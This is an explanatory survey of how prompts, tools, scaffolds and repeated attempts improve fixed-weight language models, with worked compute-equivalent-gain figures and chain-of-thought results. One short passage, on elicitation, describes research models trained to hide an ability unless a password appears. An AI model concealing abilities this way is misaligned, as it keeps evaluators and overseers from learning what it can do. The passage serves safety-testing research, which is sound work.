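# How much AI systems gain from prompts, tools and scaffolds while their weights stay fixed

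## What can change in an AI system while its weights stay fixed?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Other software usually controls what text the trained model receives, carries out its requests to other programs, records the work as it proceeds and ends it. Engineers call this software a scaffold, and many papers from 2026 call it a harness. A model and scaffold that together act on files, websites or other programs form an agent.

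Developers can improve an AI system by training the model further, which changes its weights, or by changing what surrounds the model. The second approach needs no training run, and customers who never see the weights can use it too. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, notes that many methods can raise a trained model's performance, from carefully written prompts to tool access. A safety test with a poor set-up may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

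### Basic terms

For a given input x, a language model assigns a probability to each possible output y. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, write this as p_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the weights. Training is a procedure A that takes the current weights and an example and returns slightly different weights:

θ_i = A(θ_{i−1}, (x_i, y_i))

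The error on each example is −log p_θ(y | x), which is zero when the model gives the right output a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Once the developer stops running A, the weights stay fixed, and the same input always produces the same probabilities.

Inference means running the trained model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes inference in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the input text into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The model picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so two runs on the same input can produce different text.

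The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one inference call, counting both input and output. A model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to resend the earlier conversation each time, as Codex does. Small context windows used to rule out many models for longer work. In 2024, one version of Llama 3 could handle about 8,000 tokens, too few for a long software repair, while GPT-4 Turbo could handle 128,000.

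A pass rate is the share of tasks that a system solves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. Pass@1 is the chance of success on one attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts give a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%, and a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A reader who does not know which measure a developer has reported can easily mistake the effect of extra attempts for a better model.

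### One repair, step by step

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built *SWE-agent*, an early scaffold for repairing real software, and tested it on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Models have improved greatly since then, but the loop in Codex has the same basic structure as SWE-agent's.

The scaffold starts by assembling a prompt. Codex combines general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions that apply, any notes the user keeps about the project, the current folder and finally the user's request. SWE-agent's prompt also includes a description of the bug and, optionally, a demonstration of a successful repair. A designer can rewrite or reorder any of this, or add examples.

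The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to do something. In Bolin's example, the model requests a command that prints the file README.md. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the next prompt. A designer can change which tools exist, what they do, how the prompt describes them and which folders they can access. For instance, SWE-agent has its own search commands. If a search finds more than 50 results, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a narrower query.

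A scaffold's designer also decides what text the model sees. In one SWE-agent run, the model was working on diophantine.py, a 3,093-line file of equation-solving code. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. A designer could choose a larger window, or have a search program pick out the relevant passages before the model starts.

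Later in the same run, the model wrote that the code needed to check that all the powers were the same, and it issued a command to replace lines 404 to 407. SWE-agent passes each edit through a linter, a program that looks for errors such as bad indentation. If the edit would introduce a serious error, the scaffold discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. On SWE-bench, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs contained at least one failed edit. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after a single failure that chance fell to 57.2%. The form of the edit command and the checks on it are ordinary code, which a designer can change in an afternoon.

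To test a repair, SWE-agent usually has the model write a short script that reproduces the bug and run it after each edit. Other scaffolds don't let the model decide whether to test. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes scaffolds that intercept the model's signal to stop, run the tests and send any failure back for repair.

Thoughtworks' *What is an AI agent harness?* describes the part of the loop where the agent changes the code, a test fails, the failure message goes into the model's context, and the agent changes the code again. Each round lengthens the prompt, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request, so the scaffold also has to keep the history from overflowing the context window. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set limit. SWE-agent keeps the last five results in full and shortens each older one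 to a single line. The designer again chooses what to keep, and a bad choice can remove a detail that the repair depends on.

In Codex, the loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. SWE-agent also had a spending limit of $4 per problem, after which it submitted whatever edits existed. The median successful run with GPT-4 Turbo took 12 steps and cost $1.21. After the loop ends, the benchmark runs its own tests on the repaired code. These are separate from any tests the model ran during the loop, so a repair can pass the model's tests and still fail the benchmark.

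None of these steps changes the model's weights. The second edit may be better than the first because the model's input now includes the error message, but the next repair starts from the same weights. Information carries over to that repair only if the scaffold has saved it as text.

### Four sources of gain

With θ fixed, the function from input to output probabilities is fixed too. A designer can still change the input, give the outputs effects in the world, draw more outputs, or change the program that does all this. That gives four sources of gain:

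- **Text in the context window:** instructions, worked examples and written notes.
- **Tools and retrieval:** programs that the model can call, and searches that fetch stored text for it.
- **More attempts or copies:** several tries at the same task, or several running copies of the model that divide the work or check each other.
- **The scaffold that joins them:** the loop, the checks, the handling of history and the rules for stopping.

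The sources of gain overlap and depend on one another. A retrieved document reaches the model as text in the context window, and five attempts at a repair help little unless something selects the best one. So we can't simply add up the gains measured for each source in separate experiments.

There is also no agreed list of a scaffold's parts, and papers divide much the same software in different ways. Shah and Kathrotia divide it into four parts: context and state, control of the agent, the interface for actions, and verification and recovery. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, list six, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists eight. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) instead describes a harness by what it determines, such as what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and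 when it may stop.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, as everything other than the model. This includes the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Changing either setting leaves the weights fixed. But the paper also counts the choice of model as part of the harness. Switching to a stronger model replaces the weights, so any resulting improvement is not a gain from the scaffold around a fixed model.

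### Where fine-tuning begins

Fine-tuning runs the training procedure again on a trained model, usually with a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This produces a new θ, which affects how the model responds to every later input. A page of advice in the prompt affects only the calls that include it, and deleting the page restores the old behaviour exactly. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small part of the weights and so need fewer computing resources, but they are still training.

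Mixed systems are harder to classify. Some scaffolds send different parts of a task to different models without retraining any of them. Others include a small trained component. In Turbo Harness, an example listed by Shah and Kathrotia, a small policy learns by reinforcement learning to choose changes to the scaffold for each task. The main model stays fixed, but training the policy produced part of the gain.

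Earlier training also affects how much a fixed model gains from its scaffold. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights. A model with that training may do much better when it gets a terminal because it has already learned how to use one, while an older model might do nothing useful with it.

### Drawing out an ability and adding a means of acting

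Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out what a model can do. In safety testing, the word often covers both prompts and tools, but it can refer to two different things.

In one case the ability is already in the weights, but the set-up fails to bring it out. *The Elicitation Game* studies language models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless a password appears. Without the password the model seems to lack the ability, although its weights are the same. Abilities can also go unnoticed by accident, and people have drawn unsuspected ones out of models long after their release. Guo and colleagues treat prompting techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, as ways to bring out abilities the model already has. They argue that prompting helps a model express what it knows but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. That is true of a prompt that only rewords the request, but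 a prompt that includes the relevant manual does supply knowledge, at least while the manual stays in the context window.

In the other case, the scaffold lets the model do something it could not do alone, however the prompt was worded. A model without tools can write a test for a piece of code and guess the outcome, but it cannot run the test. It also cannot read a file that nobody has shown it.

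Withholding a tool can help limit what a model can do by blocking abilities that depend on the tool. It doesn't block an ability hidden in the model itself, which anyone can use if they find the right prompt.

It is difficult to tell from scores alone whether a change has brought out a latent ability or added a new one. Donoway and colleagues examine this question for fine-tuning, which can do either. A latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, they note, and accuracy can rise in both cases. They propose a measure called excess description length, which estimates how much usable information training adds to the weights. It is the sum of the model's errors on n training examples, each taken just before the model learns from that example, minus n times the finished model's average error on fresh examples. If the errors on three examples are 3, 2 and 1 bits, and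 the finished model's error is 1 bit per example, the excess description length is 6 − 3 = 3 bits. Bringing out a latent ability should take less information than teaching a new one, so the measure ought to grow differently with the amount of data in the two cases. But it requires a record of training, which a change of prompt or tool doesn't produce, so testers of a fixed model have to vary the set-up and observe the results.

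### Why a score belongs to the model and scaffold together

The notation makes the dependence plain. Shah and Kathrotia write h for the scaffold, τ for the full record of one run and R(τ) for the verdict, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The pass rate is the average verdict over tasks and runs:

S(θ, h) = E[R(τ)]

A system's score S(θ, h) depends on both its weights θ and its scaffold, or harness, h. Training changes θ, while the gain from a new scaffold with θ fixed is S(θ, h₂) − S(θ, h₁). A benchmark result that names only the model therefore omits the scaffold, which also affects the score. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 SWE-bench problems with three scaffolds. It solved 2.7% when it had to write a fix in one attempt from retrieved files, 11.0% with a plain command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent. Anthropic describes testing an agent as "evaluating the harness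 and the model working together".

One remedy is to give every model the same scaffold. The Bash Only leaderboard of SWE-bench does this with a simple loop and a command line, so that differences in score reflect the models more than their scaffolds. But no scaffold is neutral, because models differ in how they format tool calls and follow instructions. Shah and Kathrotia report that a scaffold tuned for one model can underperform with another and even reverse their ranking. Scores from a shared scaffold are also weak evidence of how well each model would do with one built for it, which a safety tester usually needs to know.

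Records of individual runs can help show what caused a failure. Shah and Kathrotia blame the scaffold when the model identified the right repair but the edit tool rejected its format, or when the loop stopped before any test ran. They blame the model when every tool worked and the relevant text stayed in the model's context, but repeated attempts still failed on the substance of the problem. The fault can also lie with the task or its grader. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task is more often broken than beyond the model's ability. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

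## How much training compute are these gains worth?

Gains from prompts, tools and scaffolds are hard to compare across benchmarks. Ten percentage points on a set of maths problems may be a much bigger improvement than ten points on a multiple-choice quiz, and some benchmarks don't use percentages at all. Training compute, the computation used to set a model's weights, can serve as a common unit. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so we can measure a gain by how much larger a training run would have to be to raise the score by the same amount.

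*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for a range of techniques and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. It used published results for models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, which makes the figures historical, but later work on scaffolds still cites them.

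### The definition

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For a language model with N weights that trains on D tokens of text, a standard approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

1. Take a model with training compute C and measure its score, p, without the technique.
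2. Measure the same model's score with the technique, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means a bare model would need five times the training compute to match the improved one. A gain of 1 means the technique has no effect, and a gain below 1 means it makes the model perform worse. The definition assumes that developers divide training compute in the best way between model size and the amount of training text.

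Step 3 is the hard one, because researchers don't train new models just to find how much compute a bare model would need to reach p*. Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute and still scored lower, a bare model would need more than 20 times the compute to match the smaller one. Most of their entries are lower bounds for this reason. When the smaller model fell just short of the larger one, they used the compute ratio as a rough estimate. When a paper tested at least three sizes of bare model, they could also fit a curve to the scores and read C′ from it.

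A lower bound on one benchmark can overstate what a technique is worth in general. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues kept the highest ratio they found unless they had a specific reason to reject it. They also used only the benchmarks they considered most representative in each paper.

### Chain of thought in PaLM

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, in this case by showing it a few worked examples. Google's PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and all three trained on 780 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the chain-of-thought prompt raised the score of the 62-billion version by more than growing to 540 billion weights did. The amount of text cancels out, so the gain is simply the ratio of the sizes:

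C′/C ≈ (6 × 540 billion × 780 billion) / (6 × 62 billion × 780 billion) = 540/62 ≈ 9

The same comparison gives a factor of about 9 on a second maths benchmark and on a set of common-sense questions about sport. On a puzzle about joining letters, even the 8-billion-parameter version gained more from the prompt than from growing to 540 billion parameters, so the factor is above 67. The paper's other benchmarks showed smaller improvements.

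The prompt requires no extra training, but the reasoning can be ten times as long as the answer, so each answer can take up to ten times the inference compute. A model's compute per token is roughly proportional to its number of weights. PaLM-62B with long reasoning can therefore use about as much compute per answer as PaLM-540B answering directly. The prompt saves training compute, but a company that answers millions of questions may not save much compute overall.

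PaLM-540B was also trained on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than a well-planned model with the same training compute would have been. That made it easier for the smaller model to outperform it with a prompt. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a later family of models whose size and training text were probably better balanced. They compared versions with 52 and 175 billion weights on eight benchmarks. On seven of them, the gain from chain of thought was between 1.2 and 2.

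The eighth benchmark, a set of algebra questions called Aqua, gave a gain of 0.05, which they dismissed as meaningless. The larger bare model had scored lower on it than the smaller one, so the curve sloped down instead of up. Yet chain of thought raised the 175-billion version's Aqua score by more than ten points. Most of the other seven benchmarks involved little maths, which may also explain their low figures. The "about 9" figure applies to particular tasks and a weak comparison model. On general knowledge questions, the same technique helped less than doubling the training compute would have.

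### The full set of results

Davidson and colleagues sorted techniques into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing several answers and picking one) and data (better examples for fine-tuning). The table below groups their results by whether the technique trains any weights. It gives the one-time compute for fine-tuning as a share of the original training compute, and inference compute as a multiple of the amount used without the technique, so 1× means no change.

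| Technique | Category | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No training** | | | | |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | Prompting | About 2 to more than 26 | 0 | 5× to 50× |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | About 9 on several benchmarks, more than 67 on one | 0 | Up to 10× |
| Tree of thoughts (search over partial solutions) | Scaffolding | No estimate | 0 | About 100× |
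| Parsel (splits a program into separate functions) | Scaffolding | No estimate | Not given | Not given |
| LATS agent (search over actions, with feedback) | Scaffolding | More than 10 on HumanEval | 0 | About 80× |
| **Some training** | | | | |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Tools | None to more than 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Tools | More than 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
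| Retrieval of similar text | Tools | More than 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× |
| Trained verifier picks from 100 answers | Solution choice | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| Verifier trained on each step of reasoning | Solution choice | About 8 over the earlier verifier | 0.001% | 1× |
| AlphaCode's methods for choosing programs | Solution choice | About 6 | 0.45% | Under 2× |
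| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | 10% | 1× |
| The same, with a majority vote over answers | Data | More than 6 in science, more than 2,000 in maths | 10% | More than 16× or 64× |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | Data | About 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own coding puzzles | Data | More than 22 | 0.04% | 1× |
| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and ratings) | Data | None to more than 3,900 | 0.31% | 1× |

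Most of the gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and several to more than 20 times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, published a summary under the same title. It describes some of the techniques as worth 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost, but later on the same page it gives the typical range as 5 to 30 times. The 1% covers only the one-time compute, not human labour or the extra cost of every later answer. The verifier that judges each step of reasoning needed 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

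Of the fourteen rows that carry a figure, eleven involve fine-tuning, so the 5-to-20 claim does not measure the value of prompts, tools and scaffolds alone. Toolformer, for instance, was a small model that its developers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, maths and dates. Toolformer's figure includes both the tools and the training in how to use them, and the published scores don't allow the two to be separated. Its translation tool did not significantly improve translation.

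The WebGPT figure measures the effect of more fine-tuning data, so it has even less to do with tools. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on records of people using a web browser to answer questions. Davidson and colleagues found that using eight times as many of these records helped more than growing the model from 13 to 175 billion weights. That growth is about 13-fold, which is where the gain of 13 comes from. The models on both sides of the comparison had the browser.

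With a trained verifier, only the model that judges the answers needs training. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, comes closer to showing the effect of extra attempts alone. It generated a large number of candidate programs and submitted ten of them. The version with 300 million weights did better with a million candidates per problem than the 9-billion version did with a thousand. Generating a thousand times as many candidates therefore helped more than training the larger version, which took about 100 times as much compute. Generating more candidates changes no weights, but AlphaCode chose among them using tests written by a fine-tuned model.

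### The three figures for fixed weights

That leaves few-shot prompting, chain of thought and LATS. The few-shot results come from GPT-3. On two question-answering benchmarks, the version with 6.7 billion weights and several solved examples beat the 13-billion version with one example or none, a gain worth about 2 times the training compute. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it beat the 175-billion version with no examples, a gain worth more than 26 times the training compute. The comparison with no examples may partly measure whether a 2020 model could work out what sort of answer was expected. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and one solved example could show it the format.

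LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is the only agent with an estimate of how much training compute its gain is worth. It tries several possible next steps, runs the code it has written, and uses the results to decide which attempt to continue. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI had not published either model's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues used outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. From these, they estimated that LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

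This result is uncertain because it depends on which published scores are compared. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024) collected four published HumanEval scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. The developers of LATS had reported 86.9% for their agent with GPT-3.5, well above the lowest of these scores and level with the highest. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reran LATS five times and found an average of 80.4%, close to the 79% average of the four GPT-4 scores. GPT-3.5 with LATS therefore roughly matched GPT-4 but did not clearly beat it, so "about 10" is a fairer estimate on this benchmark than "more than 10".

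LATS also used more inference compute than first estimated. Davidson and colleagues multiplied a maximum depth of 8 by 5 options at each step and 2 calls for each option, which gives 80 times the inference compute of a single answer. The LATS developers later confirmed to Lifland and colleagues that the right figure was about 168 times. Much of this compute may have been unnecessary. In *AI Agents That Matter*'s tests, another agent, LDB, reached 80.2% with GPT-3.5 at a cost of $0.63, while LATS reached 80.4% at a cost of $9.49.

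Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain from LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, is equivalent to using about 400 times the training compute. LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, an earlier agent. With a plain prompt, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 15 points. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, then a 39-point gain is equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. This calculation extrapolates well beyond its only two data points, and Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

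An experiment from the same period suggests a much smaller number. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a series of agents on 195 tasks such as fixing a server, building a small website and answering research questions. OpenAI's fine-tuning raised GPT-4's success rate with a basic scaffold from 5% to 30%, about the same improvement as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts, more tools and a trained model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. Together, these raised the rate only to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

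The arithmetic behind the HotpotQA figure can be applied here too. If switching between the two models represents ten times the compute and about 26 points, an 8-point gain is worth 10^(8/26), or about twice the compute. This estimate is no more reliable than the figure of 400, but the same method, with the same pair of model generations, gives answers that differ by a factor of about 200 depending on the agent and the tasks. METR also ran two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did worse than its basic scaffold with the same model. On these tasks, choosing either of them over the basic scaffold would have meant a compute-equivalent gain below 1.

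### Where the measure breaks down

A compute-equivalent gain is a ratio, so it can be large either because the technique helps a lot or because extra training compute helps very little. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds only one point on a benchmark, a prompt that adds two points has a compute-equivalent gain of 100. If extra compute doesn't raise the score at all, the ratio has no upper limit.

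In other cases C′ does not exist, because no amount of training compute gives a bare model the means of acting that a tool provides. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access, which would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access on any task that involves acting on the internet. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the agents they reviewed, including one that planned and ran chemical experiments and another that played Minecraft. They suggest comparing agents with each other instead, but in 2023 they found little data for doing so. The measure is therefore least useful for scaffolds that add a means of acting, and most current agents depend on such scaffolds.

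The published results are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to present a new technique on tasks where it does well, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger bare model when the technique beats that model. Without that comparison, no ratio can be calculated. The retrieval figure of 43, for example, comes from a dataset whose text, according to Lifland and colleagues, closely resembled text in the training data. Retrieval barely helped on two other datasets.

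The gain can also vary with model size. Chain of thought usually helped larger PaLM models more than smaller ones, so a figure measured at one size may not hold at another. Davidson and colleagues lack confidence in any single estimate but consider the whole set informative about what a typical technique was worth. That argument works if the errors are independent, but several of them, such as the choice of favourable benchmarks and the undertrained comparison models, bias the estimates in the same direction.

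### Why the gains cannot be multiplied

Multiplying a factor of 26 for few-shot prompting by a factor of 9 for chain of thought gives 234, but the two together are worth that much training compute only if chain of thought helps a model that already has solved examples as much as it helps a model without them.

Multiplying the gains from two techniques often gives the wrong combined gain. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, and each of two prompts, used alone, raises the score to 70 by preventing the same 20 careless errors. If each prompt is worth 5 times the training compute, multiplication predicts 25 times for both, but the score with both is still 70, so the gain is still 5 times. The combined gain can also be larger than the product, since extra attempts help more when a good checker can pick among them.

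The effect of adding a second technique can vary widely between benchmarks, as it did for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text. Davidson and colleagues fitted curves to Minerva's scores with and without a majority vote, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. The vote raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, from 5 to 12 on a set of science questions, from 67 to 2,400 on university course problems, and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on MATH, a set of competition problems. The increase was a factor of 1.2 on GSM8K and about 700 on MATH. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these figures as implausibly high and attribute them to the fitted curve. Even without the MATH result, the factor varies too much for a single value for majority voting to be multiplied with the gains from other techniques.

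Lifland and colleagues also estimated what majority voting was worth without the fine-tuning, which gives a fourth figure for fixed weights. On one maths benchmark, voting added 9 points, while about seven times as much training compute added 25. Voting was therefore worth a 7^(9/25)-fold increase in training compute, or about 2 times. Across five benchmarks, their estimates ranged from about 1.4 to 2 times.

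Davidson and colleagues suspected that each added technique brings a smaller gain, but they couldn't check because too few papers had tested techniques both separately and together. Systems that combined techniques had the highest gains in their survey, but those estimates were among the ones they trusted least.

### An attempt to forecast the gains

Lifland and colleagues collected these figures to forecast future gains. Working with SaferAI, a group that assesses the risks of AI models, they wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after its weights leaked. Nobody can recall a leaked model, and people can keep applying new techniques to it for years.

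They began by guessing each technique's gain on an "average task". Because they could not simply multiply the gains, they gave each technique a "composability" between 0 and 1. If the techniques in a category already have a combined gain of R, and a new one has a smaller gain g and composability c, the new total is R × g^c. A composability of 1 means full multiplication, and 0 means the new technique adds nothing. For prompting, they started with a gain of 26 for solved examples, gave chain of thought a gain of 3 and a composability of 0.5, and got 26 × √3, or about 45.

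To combine the five categories, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

G = G₀ × G₁^M × G₂^(M²) × G₃^(M³) × G₄^(M⁴)

They set M at 0.6, a value they describe as arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Their totals for prompting and scaffolding, the two categories that mostly leave weights fixed, were 45 and 44. For these two alone, the combined gain with M at 0.6 is 45 × 44^0.6, or about 440. It falls to 140 with M at 0.3 and rises to 930 with M at 0.8, while plain multiplication would give almost 2,000. The inputs are just as uncertain. The 26 for solved examples comes from SuperGLUE, and the same entry in their table lists six other results between 1 and 2 and two above 200.

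With all five categories, the total grew about 10-fold per year, ranging from about 4-fold to 40-fold as M went from 0.3 to 0.8. This estimate includes fine-tuning, so it is not a forecast for fixed weights. It also includes growth in inference spending, because newer techniques tended to use more compute per answer. Lifland and colleagues thought that including this growth made their estimate too high, but that the techniques they had missed might offset this.

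They also doubted that such a trend could continue for long on one model. They argued that no scaffold could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the total gain from scaffolding GPT-2 on that task must be limited. They mainly concluded that the available data could not support a good forecast and that someone should run experiments. They recommended that future work mostly track scores directly instead of converting them into compute. Lifland later advised taking the tenfold figure "very lightly" in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (May 2025). His own estimate of about 6.3 times per year covers all progress in AI software, including better ways of training new models.

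### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates measured in training compute also describe new models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This estimate includes gains from fine-tuning and other changes to the weights. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports the kind of experiment that Davidson and colleagues had wanted, in which researchers train small models with and without an improvement and compare the compute each needs to reach the same error. But the experiment tested changes to a model's design and training, so it doesn't measure gains from prompts or scaffolds.

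Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) gives an estimate that separates out a part of the gain that leaves the weights alone. It examines models that developers have trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve of score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across benchmarks and models, the central estimate was around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

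Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run with or without extended thinking with the same weights. This let Epoch AI divide its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a part from training and a part from longer thinking, which were roughly equal. Because these gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives a factor of about 3 for each part. The factor of 3 from longer thinking required 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, and it depended on earlier training that had taught the model to use them. The split also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not explicitly confirmed. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked.

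More recently, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured scaffolds by price instead of training compute. They used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds and records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They equate this saving with roughly two years of progress in models, which cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year.

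Unlike training compute, price can be used to compare two agents on a task that no bare model could attempt. It also includes the inference costs that the 2023 gains left out. But a hundredfold saving in price is not a compute-equivalent gain of 100, and the size of the saving depends heavily on the scaffold used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues compared everything with one general-purpose scaffold, and some models did worse after switching from it. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) used METR's own default scaffolds as the baseline and found no advantage for either specialised product.

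## How much do prompts and written notes add?

Instructions, worked examples and step-by-step prompts all work by changing the text that a fixed model receives. An instruction can describe the task or the form of the answer. Worked examples give the model a pattern, which it tends to continue.

### Why written steps help

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the same arithmetic problem. Someone is pouring 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water into 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water, but spills one litre of the orange drink. How much water is in the remaining 24 litres?

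Mathstral, a model trained for maths, solved it in steps. Leaving out one calculation that it didn't need, they were:

- Orange drink left: 10 − 1 = 9 litres
- Water in the orange drink: 9 × 2/3 = 6 litres
- Water in the pineapple drink: 15 × 3/5 = 9 litres
- Total water: 6 + 9 = 15 litres

Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, began its reply with "16 liters". It then calculated the same 6 and 9 litres and added them to get 15, but kept calculating and ended by repeating its first answer of 16.

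A model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before the first word of its reply. Llama had to solve the whole problem within that limit, while Mathstral could do one small sum at a time because each result it wrote became part of the input for the next step. A model that answers directly draws its answer from p_θ(y | x), while a model that has written steps r draws it from p_θ(y | x, r). The weights θ are the same, but the input now contains most of the solution. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes this as extending the model's computation beyond its layers. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, so once "16" was in Llama's context window, it influenced everything that followed.

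Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to expose the difference between the two models, and Llama writes good solutions to some other problems. In a test of Llama alone, they found that starting its replies with "Let's think step by step" raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 67.3% to 81.4%. The gains were larger when such prompts were new. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the original chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 16% to 47% in 2022.

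*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that chain of thought helps mainly with maths and symbolic reasoning, and that largely the same tasks benefited with or without worked examples. This fits the explanation above, since a question that depends on recalling one fact has few intermediate results to write down.

### What worked examples teach

Worked examples often teach a model more about the form of an answer than about how to find it. Several studies reviewed in *Opening the Black Box* found that models can still reach correct answers after seeing examples with invalid reasoning, as long as the examples are relevant and coherently structured.

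Pushkin and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B show how easily better formatting can be mistaken for better reasoning. When a simple program looked for the final answer in each reply, the model scored 3.0% with one example (a solved problem) in the prompt and 81.1% with sixteen. But with one example, 96.5% of the replies did not give the answer in the form the program expected. When the researchers instead prompted the model to restate its final answer as a single number, the same solutions scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen.

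The table gives average GSM8K scores over ten runs, using the more reliable way of reading the answers.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight solved problems from the dataset | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight solutions written by the model itself | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

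Mathstral and Qwen did worse with human-written examples than with no prompt at all. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracted the models from the problem. Examples in a model's own style avoided most of this loss, but the resulting scores were within 0.6 points of those with the single-sentence prompt. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also found that examples mainly affected the output format of Qwen2.5 models and did not improve their reasoning.

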